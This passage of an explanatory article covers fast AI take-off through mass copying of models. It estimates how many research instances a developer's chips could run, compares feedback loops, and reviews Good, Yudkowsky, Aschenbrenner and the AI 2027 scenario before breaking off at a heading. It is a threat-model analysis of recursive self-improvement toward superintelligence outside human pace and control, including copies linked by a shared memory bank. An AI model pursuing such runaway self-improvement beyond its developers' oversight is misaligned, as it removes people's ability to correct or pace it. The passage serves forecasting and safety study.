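# Fast AI take-off through mass copying: how many instances could run, how quickly versions could improve, and what could slow them

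## What a fast AI take-off is

An AI take-off is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability at research to far beyond it. In a fast take-off, this period lasts weeks or months. The idea dates from the 1960s, but the version discussed in 2026 rests on the fact that a developer can now run many copies of a trained model at once on computers it already has.

In the simplest scenario, a company trains a model that can do the work of an AI researcher. It starts many instances of that model (an instance, or copy, is one running session) and has them work on improving AI. They find better methods, the company uses these to build a better model, and instances of the new model take over the research. The new instances are more capable or cheaper to run, so the next version comes sooner or improves by more. If each cycle takes weeks, many cycles fit in a year,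 and AI could far surpass human researchers before people outside the company noticed much. The copies here are ones that a developer runs on its own computers, not ones that a model makes of itself elsewhere without permission.

Experts disagree about whether any of this would happen. In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, brought AI researchers, policy experts and forecasters together to discuss it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reported no consensus on whether progress is more likely to accelerate or to level off. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP.

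### Training a model and running it

The models are neural networks, very large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. To set the weights, a training program gives the network a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of words. Further training, known as post-training, makes the model useful. For example, the model might attempt mathematics or programming problems while the training program strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

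Once training ends, the model's weights are stored as a file. Running the model, which engineers call "inference", means loading that file onto chips and passing an input through it to get an output. This doesn't change the weights, so any number of instances can use the same ones, each on its own task. Adding an instance takes some available chips, while educating a new human researcher takes a couple of decades.

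Running a model also takes far less computing power than training one. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, says training takes 100 to 1,000 times as much. This ratio is loose, because training is a single job and running continues for as long as anyone uses the model. Still, a company with enough chips to train a leading model has enough to run a great many copies of it afterwards.

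Better models come from better algorithms (the methods of training and running them), more or better data, and more computing power. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, count algorithms and data as software, along with the code and working practices of the research itself, and count chips as hardware. Software improvements can enlarge the research effort in two ways. If the instances find a way to halve the computing power each one needs, the same data centre can run twice as many. If they find a way to get more out of each hour of training, the same chips can produce a more capable model, which makes each instance a better researcher. Either way, the effective workforce, meaning the number of human researchers whose output the instances would match, grows without any new chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that this workforce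 would start in the millions at one leading developer, if expert-level models cost about as much to run as today's models do.

AI has already sped up AI training on a small scale. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI's research team, had an AI agent speed up the training of Nanochat, a chatbot he had built that is about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, reprinted from The Economist, reports that Karpathy had cut the training time to just over two hours through months of work. The agent cut it to one hour and 48 minutes in two days, and to one hour and 39 minutes five days later. Among other changes, it picked better starting values and widened the span of text the model attends to. Karpathy said that none of the changes were novel, but that he had missed them. This is only half of a self-improvement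 loop, because the agent improved a model much weaker than itself, which could not have taken over the agent's job.

### Three claims in one

People often run together three claims when they describe the scenario, and the evidence for them is of very different quality.

One is that copying is quick. This follows from what weights are, and hardly anyone disputes it.

Another claim is that many copies do much more research than a few. Facts about files or chips can't settle this. If a thousand instances all have the same idea, or all wait for the same experiment to finish, most of them add nothing. Economists call part of this problem the "stepping on toes" effect. Twice as many researchers working at the same time produce less than twice as much, because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. A company that started a million instances would therefore know fairly little about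 how much faster its research would go until it had watched them work.

Another claim is that each new version arrives sooner than the last, but training time limits how far this can go. Even if the instances produced every idea the next model needs in a single afternoon, the company would still have to train that model. If training takes three months, the loop can repeat at most four times a year, however many instances are running. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time. He distinguishes it from the doubling time, in which some measure of AI capability doubles. The doubling time can fall while the generation time stays the same. If the generation time is three months and each trip doubles capability, the doubling time is also three months. If later trips multiply capability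 by eight, the doubling time falls to one month, although new versions still arrive every three months.

So even if this last claim is false, progress could still accelerate, provided that the jumps get bigger. But if the generation time stayed at three months, a take-off could not finish in a few weeks.

### Good's argument and recursive self-improvement

The mathematician Irving John Good, who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, published the reasoning behind a fast take-off in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence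 far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. Quotations often omit this condition, but Nick Bostrom includes it in his book *Superintelligence*.

Good also thought it more likely than not that such a machine would be built in the twentieth century, and the website Boys Who Cried AI lists this among failed predictions. The missed date doesn't weaken his argument, which is about what would happen if such a machine were built. But the premise that a machine can design a better machine doesn't imply anything about how long the design takes or how much better the result is. If each improvement is smaller than the last, the whole series might amount to very little. *Intelligence explosion microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) therefore identifies the key issue as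 "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further improvement comes from putting a gain in intelligence back into the search for more.

Good's machine had to beat every human at every intellectual task. In the copying scenario, a model that only matches a competent AI researcher might be enough for a fast take-off if a company can run a very large number of copies, since their number could make up for what each one lacks in ability. The second claim concerns how far it could do so.

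The repeated process is usually called recursive self-improvement, but writers differ on how much of the work AI must do for the term to apply. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reserves it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds, "We are not there yet". By then Claude wrote most of Anthropic's code and could match skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but it was still a good deal worse than they were at choosing what to work on. Ord uses the term more broadly, including for cases where people still do almost everything and cases where the gains soon fade. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether recursive self-improvement is happening comes from this difference in definition. It has already begun if the term covers AI systems that help to build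 better AI systems, which then do the same, but it may be years off or may never come if the term requires full autonomy.

A feedback loop can be real but too weak to matter. *Superintelligence 6*, a guide for a reading group on Bostrom's book, uses Google as an example. Suppose Google makes finding things on the internet 10% faster. If its own employees spend perhaps 0.5% of their working hours searching, they save 0.05% of their time, and the company's next improvement comes about 1.0005 times as fast. Bostrom uses the word "crossover" for the point beyond which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own actions rather than from other people's work on it. The runaway part of the scenario starts around there.

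### What "fast" has meant

Writers define "fast" and "slow" take-offs so differently that two of them could expect the same timeline but describe it with opposite words. Bostrom classifies take-offs by how long AI takes to go from human level to superintelligence, meaning AI radically smarter than people. A fast take-off lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries, with no category for weeks. In the reference entry *AI takeoff* on the forum LessWrong, a "hard" take-off, or "FOOM", can last minutes, days or months. A textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, uses "slow" for gradual improvement over months or years. A gradual take-off lasting six months would be moderate by Bostrom's definition, slow by the textbook's and possibly hard by the LessWrong entry's.

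Other definitions are based on economic output instead of the machine's abilities. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that a slow take-off was more likely. According to the research project AI Impacts, he meant that world output would double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubled within one year. Even this "slow" take-off would require growth of about 19% a year, several times the current rate. The essay *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI might improve steadily for years but do little for the economy until it was nearly transformative. The output figures would then show a fast take-off even though the technology had taken off slowly.

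A take-off can be both gradual and fast. Tom Davidson, a researcher who models take-off speeds, predicted about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within a further year. The blog essay *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though its height has no sudden jumps.

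The speed of a take-off through mass copying is best measured by the growth of AI research ability, because that ability is used to improve the next AI systems. World output may lag well behind, particularly if a company keeps its best models for its own use.

### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought, distinguishes three loops by what the AI improves. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data, post-training and anything else that makes better use of existing chips. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of semiconductor companies such as NVIDIA, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines TSMC needs. Each factory then makes better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine raw materials, build more factories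 and make more chips.

Every loop has a delay. A new chip factory takes years to build. New chip technology can go into existing factories, but the manufacturer must install it and then make enough chips to be useful, which takes many months. A software improvement needs no new hardware and can go straight into the next training run, which takes about three months for a leading model. Some improvements take much less time because developers can fine-tune an existing model (train it a little further) or give it better tools.

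That is why only the software loop could complete a cycle within weeks, and only through changes that avoid a full training run or after training had become much shorter. More advanced AI might eventually shorten the delays in the chip loops too, but that AI would have to come first, and it would most likely come from better software. AI research happens almost entirely on computers, and the companies that would automate it have direct access to their own workflows and can generate the data they need. Chip research depends more on specialised knowledge that masters pass on to apprentices, in firms that do not build AI models.

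Chan and colleagues use the term "software-driven intelligence explosion" for the case in which the software loop alone, with a roughly constant stock of chips, compresses advances that would otherwise take years into months or less. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill gave the software loop, the fastest of the three, about a 50% chance of sustaining accelerating progress by itself, compared with about 75% for software and chip technology together and about 90% for all three loops. They called these numbers very rough and set aside human obstacles such as regulation and conflict. In one scenario they found fairly plausible, AI software improves rapidly until each chip does about a thousand times as much useful work, then slows down, and further acceleration has to wait for better chips and more factories.

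## How many copies of a model can run at once

If the stock of chips stays fixed, the software loop starts with as many AI researchers as those chips can run. Published estimates for one leading company centre on 7 million to 20 million, compared with the few thousand human researchers such a company employs. Each estimate is one rough number divided by another, and either number could be off by a factor of ten.

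### What another copy needs

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words (100 tokens make about 75 words). To start the first copy, an operator loads the model's weights from storage into the memory of a group of chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a rack of 72 NVIDIA GB200 chips. The model has a trillion weights at half a byte each, so they take up 500 gigabytes, less than 4% of the rack's 13.4 terabytes of memory.

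Most further copies don't need their own set of weights, because many sessions can share the one already in memory. But each session needs its own KV cache, which stores intermediate results for the text it has read and written so far. Without this cache, the model would have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. For Kimi K2.6, the cache takes about 280 megabytes at 8,000 tokens. It grows in proportion to the length of the text, so a session of 128,000 tokens, which is not unusual for an AI agent writing software, needs about 4.5 gigabytes.

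Sharing the weights saves time as well as memory. A model writes one token at a time, and for every token the chips must move all 500 gigabytes from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. On this rack, that takes just under a thousandth of a second, whether for one session or a hundred. In Epoch AI's idealised calculation, the rack needs about 0.87 seconds to write 1,000 tokens for a single session with 8,000 tokens of input. When it runs 100 such sessions at once, it needs about 0.92 seconds to write 1,000 tokens for every one of them. Beyond around 870 sessions, the arithmetic takes longer than moving the data, so each extra session slows down all the others.

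Real racks produce less than this. Epoch AI fitted the calculation to 111 test runs and estimated that the rack produces about 400,000 tokens a second. That is enough for about 11,000 simultaneous sessions at 35 tokens a second each, roughly the slowest speed users find acceptable.

Longer sessions sharply reduce the number of copies that can run. Epoch AI estimated that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could together write 20 billion tokens a second if each request came with 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million if it came with 128,000. On those figures, a company whose AI researchers each needed 128,000 tokens of context to keep track of their work could run a fortieth as many as if they each needed 8,000. The true reduction is probably smaller, because Epoch AI assumed that the chips process the whole input again for each request, while real systems keep earlier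 results in a KV cache and reuse them at the next step. However, SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, notes that long conversations strain the chips' fast memory, so operators have to move some of the session data to slower memory.

### From tokens to researchers

Chan and colleagues get their figure of millions of researchers from a single division. They put OpenAI's capacity at about 10 trillion (10¹³) tokens a day. For the number of tokens in a day of research they use RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from the testing organisation METR, on which models wrote an average of 500,000 (5 × 10⁵) tokens in runs of up to eight hours. So:

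10¹³ tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷, or 20 million researchers.

They then allow the number of tokens per researcher-day to be ten times higher or lower, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. They don't vary the 10 trillion, so the real uncertainty is wider.

This figure is an effective workforce, and the number of sessions running at once would be smaller. Ten trillion tokens a day is about 116 million a second, enough for 3.3 million sessions at 35 tokens a second. Each session would run around the clock and write about 3 million tokens a day, which counts as six researcher-days. This assumes that no session ever has to wait, for example for the result of an experiment.

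Chan and colleagues follow a method from *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, which the research organisation Epoch AI published in October 2025. Its answer was 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Epoch AI estimated the supply of tokens in two ways:

- **From the chips.** OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s (an NVIDIA chip that serves as the usual unit) for running models, enough for about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations a day. GPT-5 needs perhaps 100 billion to 600 billion operations per token, which gives somewhere between 10 trillion and 100 trillion tokens a day.
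- **From usage.** ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for software developers' use, that makes 20 trillion.

Epoch AI combined its estimates of how many tokens the chips can produce into a median of 19 trillion a day. It converted tokens into workers in two ways. The first assumes that a person thinks at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so the chips can support 80 million workers. The second is based on GPT-5, which typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and the chips can support only 2.4 million to 24 million workers.

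The 500,000 tokens that Chan and colleagues use lies between these two conversions, so their 20 million falls well inside Epoch AI's interval. This agreement only weakly supports either figure, since both start from much the same estimate of OpenAI's chips. Some earlier writers instead divided a company's computing power by that of a human brain, often estimated at 10¹⁵ operations a second. Epoch AI calculates that by this method OpenAI would have had only about 100,000 workers, far fewer than the token-based estimates. Nobody knows the brain's computing power precisely, and there is no particular reason why a model should need as many operations as a brain to do the same work.

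### Chips that have finished training

To estimate how many copies of a model a company's training chips could run, we can calculate how much research the model could do with the computation used to train it.

Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run known by mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At 300 billion operations per token, near the middle of the range for GPT-5, the same number of operations would produce about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ tokens. If a researcher's daily work takes 500,000 tokens, this is 3.3 billion days of research. If the training run lasted three months, the same chips could do the work of about 37 million researchers over the next three months.

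This calculation mixes two companies' models, and it overestimates the number of copies because chips perform fewer operations per second when running a model than when training one. They spend much of the time waiting for data from memory, and Epoch AI assumed they reach only 5% to 30% of their peak speed. Even if the true number is several times lower, millions of copies could run at once. The number is so large because a model processes trillions of tokens in training, and only a tiny fraction of that in a day of research.

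For a company, the gain from freeing these chips is smaller. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI already used about 44% of its computing power to run models in 2025. Using the rest as well would slightly more than double the number of copies, but would leave nothing for training the next model or for the experiments that AI researchers need. The growth of single sites since then matters more. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had computing power equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. That is about three times what OpenAI used to run all its models in the 2025 estimate.

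### How far the estimate depends on its assumptions

Chan and colleagues assume that an expert-level model would cost about as much to run as current models do, but it might cost much more. A better model may be larger and need more arithmetic per token, or it may write many more tokens before it reaches an answer. If it cost 100 times as much for the same amount of work, the central estimate would drop from 20 million researchers to 200,000, with a range of 20,000 to 2 million.

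Even 200,000 copies would far outnumber the staff of all the leading AI companies, which Epoch AI puts at around 10,000 in total, not all of them researchers. The cost of running the model would have to rise about 2,000-fold to bring the central estimate down to that number. But after even a 100-fold rise, the copies would no longer be cheap. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could do an hour of a software engineer's debugging for $1 to $10, when the engineer might earn $50 to $100. At 100 times the price, that work would cost $100 to $1,000. A company might still pay that, since there aren't 200,000 expert AI researchers to hire, but it would have to be more selective about what the copies worked on.

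A high running cost might not last long. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task and the level. A 100-fold cost disadvantage would disappear in about two years at the slowest rate and about eight months at the fastest. Part of the fall came from better chips, so software improvements alone would take longer.

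The assumption that tokens measure work is harder to check. The RE-Bench figure is the number of tokens that models wrote in up to eight hours, whether or not they achieved what an expert would have. A model that wrote half a million tokens and made no progress would still count as one researcher for one day. Epoch AI's figure from software tasks is better in this respect because it starts from the time a person needs for the same task. It also implies a smaller workforce. If a day's work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, then 10 trillion tokens a day support between about 1 million and 12 million researchers. Current models also fail at some tasks however many tokens they use, and no number of copies would be enough for those tasks.

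Estimates also depend on which tokens are counted. An agent working on a long task sends its whole history back through the model at every step, and published totals often include this rereading. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that more than 85% of the tokens agents used on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, came from text the system had already stored. Epoch AI compared its figure of 19 trillion tokens a day with the 35 trillion that Google reported, and took the similarity as reassuring. But Epoch AI later judged that a newer total, which Google published in 2026, very likely included text the models had read. If the 35 trillion did too, and the models read eight tokens for each one they wrote, Google's models were writing only about 4 trillion a day.

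Session length could matter even more. Writing 10 trillion tokens a day with a model like Kimi K2.6 would take an estimated 0.6% of all GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 if sessions were short, but about 23%, or nearly 800,000 chips, if each request had 128,000 tokens of input. Research probably involves long sessions, which is a reason to prefer the lower part of the range, even allowing for the computation saved by reusing stored text.

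OpenAI would have to switch off ChatGPT to get an effective workforce of 20 million, because the 10 trillion tokens a day are what it could generate with the chips that serve its customers. If research got a tenth of those chips, the workforce would be 2 million. A company might cut off its customers for a short time if it thought it was close to a decisive breakthrough, but it would lose the revenue that pays for its chips. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing about 10-fold a year, while the capacity to supply them was growing about 3.4-fold. Anthropic had already lowered usage limits at peak hours.

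| Case | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| All the chips that serve users, current running cost | 20 million | 2 million to 200 million |
| A tenth of those chips, current running cost | 2 million | 200,000 to 20 million |
| All of those chips, 100 times the running cost | 200,000 | 20,000 to 2 million |
| A tenth of those chips, 100 times the running cost | 20,000 | 2,000 to 200,000 |

In most of the table, the copies greatly outnumber the human researchers at any one company. At the low end of the last row, they would only about double the company's labour. The claim that a developer could run a huge AI workforce therefore holds fairly well if either of these setbacks happens alone, but it becomes doubtful if both happen and the tokens also do less work than expected. Whether even 20 million copies would do as much research as 20 million human researchers is a separate question.

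### More copies or faster copies

The operator of a rack can run many slow sessions or a few fast ones. The chips have to load all of the model's weights for each round of tokens, even if the round serves only a few sessions. Running thousands of sessions at once therefore produces far more tokens in total, but each session waits longer for its next token.

Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that measures this trade-off. It replays recorded sessions of agents fixing problems in real software, adding agents until the system can no longer maintain a required speed. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the required speeds are 20, 60 and 180 tokens a second, and every system can serve more agents at the lower speeds. Even 20 tokens a second is fast compared with human thought, which works out at about 8 tokens a second based on Epoch AI's figure.

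Other hardware can be much faster. Amazon says that Ergo, its programming model, generates over 400 tokens a second on its Trainium3 chips. Computertrends' *Amazon představil Trainium3SR* reports that the speed rises to as much as 2,200 tokens a second when a second chip, with memory built into its processor, takes over generating them. At that speed, a session would generate 190 million tokens in a day. By Chan and colleagues' conversion, this is more than a year of one researcher's work, although Ergo is not an expert-level researcher.

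Whether many slow copies or a few fast ones are better depends on the work. Ten thousand slow copies can test 10,000 separate ideas, but they help little with a proof or design in which each step depends on the one before. One fast copy may finish that kind of work sooner than any number of slow ones. A company could run both kinds, and would probably assign the fast ones to whatever work was holding up the rest.

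Efficiency gains let the same chips run more copies at a given speed. In speculative decoding, a widely used method, a small model guesses the next several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this raises a rack's total output by 1.6 to 2 times. Amazon says a new way of compressing numbers on its Trainium4 chip made the KV cache 3.5 times smaller in internal tests, with no loss of quality. That leaves room for more or longer sessions wherever memory is the limit. The software loop relies on gains that work on existing chips, and of these two, only speculative decoding does.

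### How fast capacity is growing

Developers are also buying more chips. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold.

The capacity to run agents has grown faster than raw computing power. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, Epoch AI, November 2026) compares all the AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2026 with all those sold up to a year earlier. Their combined peak arithmetic speed rose 2.6-fold, while their capacity for running agents rose 4.6-fold, with a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1 according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT. The same article explains that the measure assumes sessions with 262,000 tokens already in the KV cache, so it depends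 heavily on memory and on the links between chips. It also reports that NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300, made up 50% of the arithmetic speed but about 73% of the capacity for agents.

These are calculations of what the hardware should be able to do. When Epoch AI checked them with the model Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half of the predicted output. NVIDIA makes an even larger claim for the same chip, that it serves up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the older H200 at the highest speed in the Artificial Analysis test. But NVIDIA tuned the GB300 system for that test, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200, so part of the gap may come from the tuning.

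If the computing power of the world's chips grows 4.6-fold a year, a developer that keeps its share could run 4.6 times as many copies of the same model after a year, even with no improvement in software. OpenAI's computing power has grown at close to that rate, around fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. Another fourfold increase in 2026 would raise the estimate of 10 trillion tokens a day, which is based on 2025 figures, to 40 trillion, and the estimate of 20 million researchers to 80 million.

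Epoch AI expects the growth to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity for agents as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth of the whole stock. The move to Blackwell also brought an unusually large gain. By Epoch AI's measure, one GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200. The next step, to the Vera Rubin chips that NVIDIA has begun to ship, increases capacity by a factor of about 2.2.

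## The view that copies could produce superhuman AI within weeks or months

Millions of AI researchers would cause a fast take-off only if their discoveries soon led to much better AI researchers, which then did the same. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2013 that AI could improve itself this way, although he put little weight on the number of researchers. Later writers made copying central to the argument and added numerical estimates.

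### Yudkowsky's chain reaction

Yudkowsky started from nuclear physics, where a chain reaction grows if each neutron leads, on average, to more than one new neutron. Physicists call this average k. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly because the reaction depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that are released late. If the neutrons released immediately had produced the same k alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

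Yudkowsky's comparison between AI and uranium applies only to the arithmetic of growth. How fast an AI improves depends on the size of each gain and on how soon it can be used to produce the next one. A gain of 0.1% an hour, reinvested every hour, compounds to more than 6,000-fold in a year, far more than a 100-fold gain that arrives once a year. He therefore expected a self-improving AI to rewrite its own code or take over more existing computers long before it built new chip factories.

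Yudkowsky expected large gains because of how human intelligence evolved. Natural selection applied a roughly constant pressure to the brains of our ancestors, and he saw no sign in the fossil record that each improvement took much longer than the one before. He argued that if constant pressure produced steady gains, an AI that gets better at improving itself as it becomes more intelligent should make accelerating gains. A self-improving AI would then either get stuck early or start improving very rapidly, with little in between. He thought it might take years, months, days or even seconds to reach superintelligence.

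Much of the human advantage over chimpanzees may come from language, which lets people build on one another's knowledge. A species can gain that ability only once, so the fossil record may be weak evidence about further gains. Yudkowsky replied that humans may have barely begun to benefit from sharing knowledge, since they still can't transfer whole skills from one brain to another. Fossils are also only indirect evidence about how hard it is to improve an AI model. Yudkowsky's picture of an AI that rewrites its own code predates today's language models, whose training time slows self-improvement.

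Yudkowsky considered the number of minds less important than their size and speed, and all of these less important than the quality of their design. He guessed that quadrupling the size of researchers' brains would usually achieve more than quadrupling the number of researchers, and pointed out that no number of chimpanzees can do a human's intellectual work.

### Aschenbrenner's 100 million researchers

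In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast that AI could match the best AI researchers by the end of 2027 and that a leading company could then run the equivalent of 100 million of them.

He assumed that the company would have tens of millions of chips as powerful as NVIDIA's A100, each costing about $1 an hour. At the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens. With 30 million chips, that gives:

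3 × 10⁷ chips × $1 an hour × 33,000 tokens per dollar ≈ 10¹² tokens an hour.

If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, a trillion tokens an hour equals the thinking of about 170 million people. Aschenbrenner rounded this to 200 million, then halved it to leave chips for experiments.

The answer depends heavily on the figure of 100 tokens a minute, which Aschenbrenner called a rough order of magnitude. If a day of research takes 500,000 tokens, as Chan and colleagues assume, half of those chips would support about 24 million researchers. That is close to the estimates of how many OpenAI's actual chips could support in 2025, although Aschenbrenner was describing a much larger stock of chips in 2027.

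Aschenbrenner also expected the copies to become much faster than people. By one estimate he cites, an operator can replace 125 copies with a single copy that runs 25 times as fast, which cuts total output by four-fifths. At that rate, a company could turn 100 million copies running at five times human speed into roughly a million running at about 100 times human speed. He thought the copies would soon find efficiency gains that let all 100 million run that fast.

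His conclusion only requires this enormous workforce to speed up research tenfold. He estimated that better algorithms were cutting the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about three a year, which compounds to 100,000 over a decade. He argued that ten years of such progress in one year would produce another leap as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, starting from AI that already matched expert researchers.

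The argument allows for a great deal of waste, since it assumes that about a million-fold increase in research effort would speed up progress only tenfold. But the copies would have no more computing power for experiments than human researchers do, and Aschenbrenner considered this the most important bottleneck. He answered that copies could choose better experiments and check each one far more carefully. Colleagues at AI companies had told him that this alone could cut the computing power needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. Their estimate is informed opinion, but nobody had tested it with a workforce anything like the one he described.

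He rejected an overnight take-off. He mainly expected the step from fully automated AI researchers to vastly superhuman AI to take about a year, though it could take as little as a few months or as long as a few years. He also described a slower path, in which AI speeds up research 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027, at least 3 times a year later, and at least 10 times in 2028 or 2029. This path is slower because the last parts of a researcher's job might be hard to automate.

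### What copies can do that people can't

A copy could be more useful than an equally able person. It can work around the clock, about four times the hours of someone who works 40 hours a week. The company also needs to train and onboard only one AI researcher, and can then run as many copies as its chips allow.

Aschenbrenner asks readers to imagine 100 million copies of Alec Radford, an OpenAI researcher behind many of the company's advances. A company can't hire a second Radford, but if a model reached his level, every copy of it would too.

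Copies could also know far more than any one person. They could draw on every published paper in the field and every experiment the company had run, and share what they were working on, perhaps by reading one another's internal states directly. A company can also upgrade all the copies at once by replacing the weights, whereas each human employee has to learn new skills individually.

The advantages in hours, hiring and upgrades follow directly from what weights are. Shared learning is less certain, because what one instance learns reaches the others only through notes they read or further training. Copies with identical skills also have identical blind spots. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) guessed in *Takeoff Forecast* that the loss of diversity would slow research by 5% to 72%.

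### The AI 2027 scenario

Daniel Kokotajlo, who is also a former OpenAI researcher, and the forecaster Eli Lifland wrote that forecast to support AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a scenario they published with three co-authors in April 2025. The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month. Its central measure is the research multiplier, which is how many weeks of ordinary algorithmic progress the company makes in one week with AI's help.

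| Date in the scenario | Model | Copies | Speed relative to people | Research multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Not stated | Not stated | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Thousands by March | Not stated | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 200,000 | 30 times | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 250,000 | Not stated | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 300,000 | 50 times | 50 |
| November 2027 | Agent-5 | 400,000 | About 200 times, on average, in the first half of 2028 | Not stated |

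With a multiplier of 10, OpenBrain makes nearly a year of algorithmic progress each month, and with a multiplier of 50, it does so each week. AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress to computing power, which grows at its normal pace, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress only about fivefold.

OpenBrain runs far fewer copies than the estimates of 7 million to 20 million, partly because it uses only about 6% of its computing power to run them. Its 200,000 copies of Agent-3 do the work of 50,000 top programmers at 30 times human speed, or 1.5 million at normal speed. But they raise the multiplier only from 3 to 4, because programming is just one part of research and the rest still takes time.

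Between March and September, the number of copies multiplied by their speed grows 2.5-fold, but the multiplier grows more than twelvefold, so the rest of the growth has to come from better models. In the scenario, OpenBrain lets copies use a lot of computing power on each problem, keeps the best results, and trains the next version to reach them directly. It can then repeat the process with that version. Agent-3 copies also build training exercises for the skills they lack, such as choosing what to investigate and working in large teams. Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, even when it runs at human speed.

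In the AI Futures Project's scenario, a shared memory bank connects 400,000 copies of Agent-5 by November. The gap in ability between each copy and the best human researcher is twice the gap between that researcher and a typical OpenBrain scientist. In the next six months of the scenario, a century of history passes within this group of copies. That figure is 200 times human speed multiplied by half a year. It measures how much the copies think, and the resulting research could amount to much less than a century's worth.

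### How decades of research become months

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the pace by asking how long human researchers would need for each step without AI's help or more computing power, then dividing that time by a rising research multiplier. They start from a superhuman coder, which does all the programming in AI research better and faster than the best human. A superhuman AI researcher does the same for all of AI research. A superintelligent AI researcher is far better still, and artificial superintelligence far surpasses the best humans at every intellectual task.

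| Step | Time with human researchers only | Multiplier at start and end | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no gap | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to artificial superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

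In the step that would take humans 19 years, the multiplier rises exponentially from 25 to 250 as the work gets done. This is equivalent to a constant multiplier of about 64, so the step takes less than four months. The last step would take humans 95 years, but its effective multiplier is nearly 600, so it takes about two months.

The ranges around these medians are extremely wide. For the last step, the 80% interval for the time human researchers alone would need runs from 2.4 years to a million years. If OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March 2027, the median forecast for superintelligence is April 2028, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to beyond 2100. The scenario has superintelligence arriving in December 2027, somewhat earlier than that median.

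The result also depends on the multiplier continuing to rise. If it stayed at 25, the 114 years of human research in the last two steps would take about four and a half years. So the forecast of months requires AI that becomes vastly better at research than people, not just many expert-level copies.

### Where the multipliers come from

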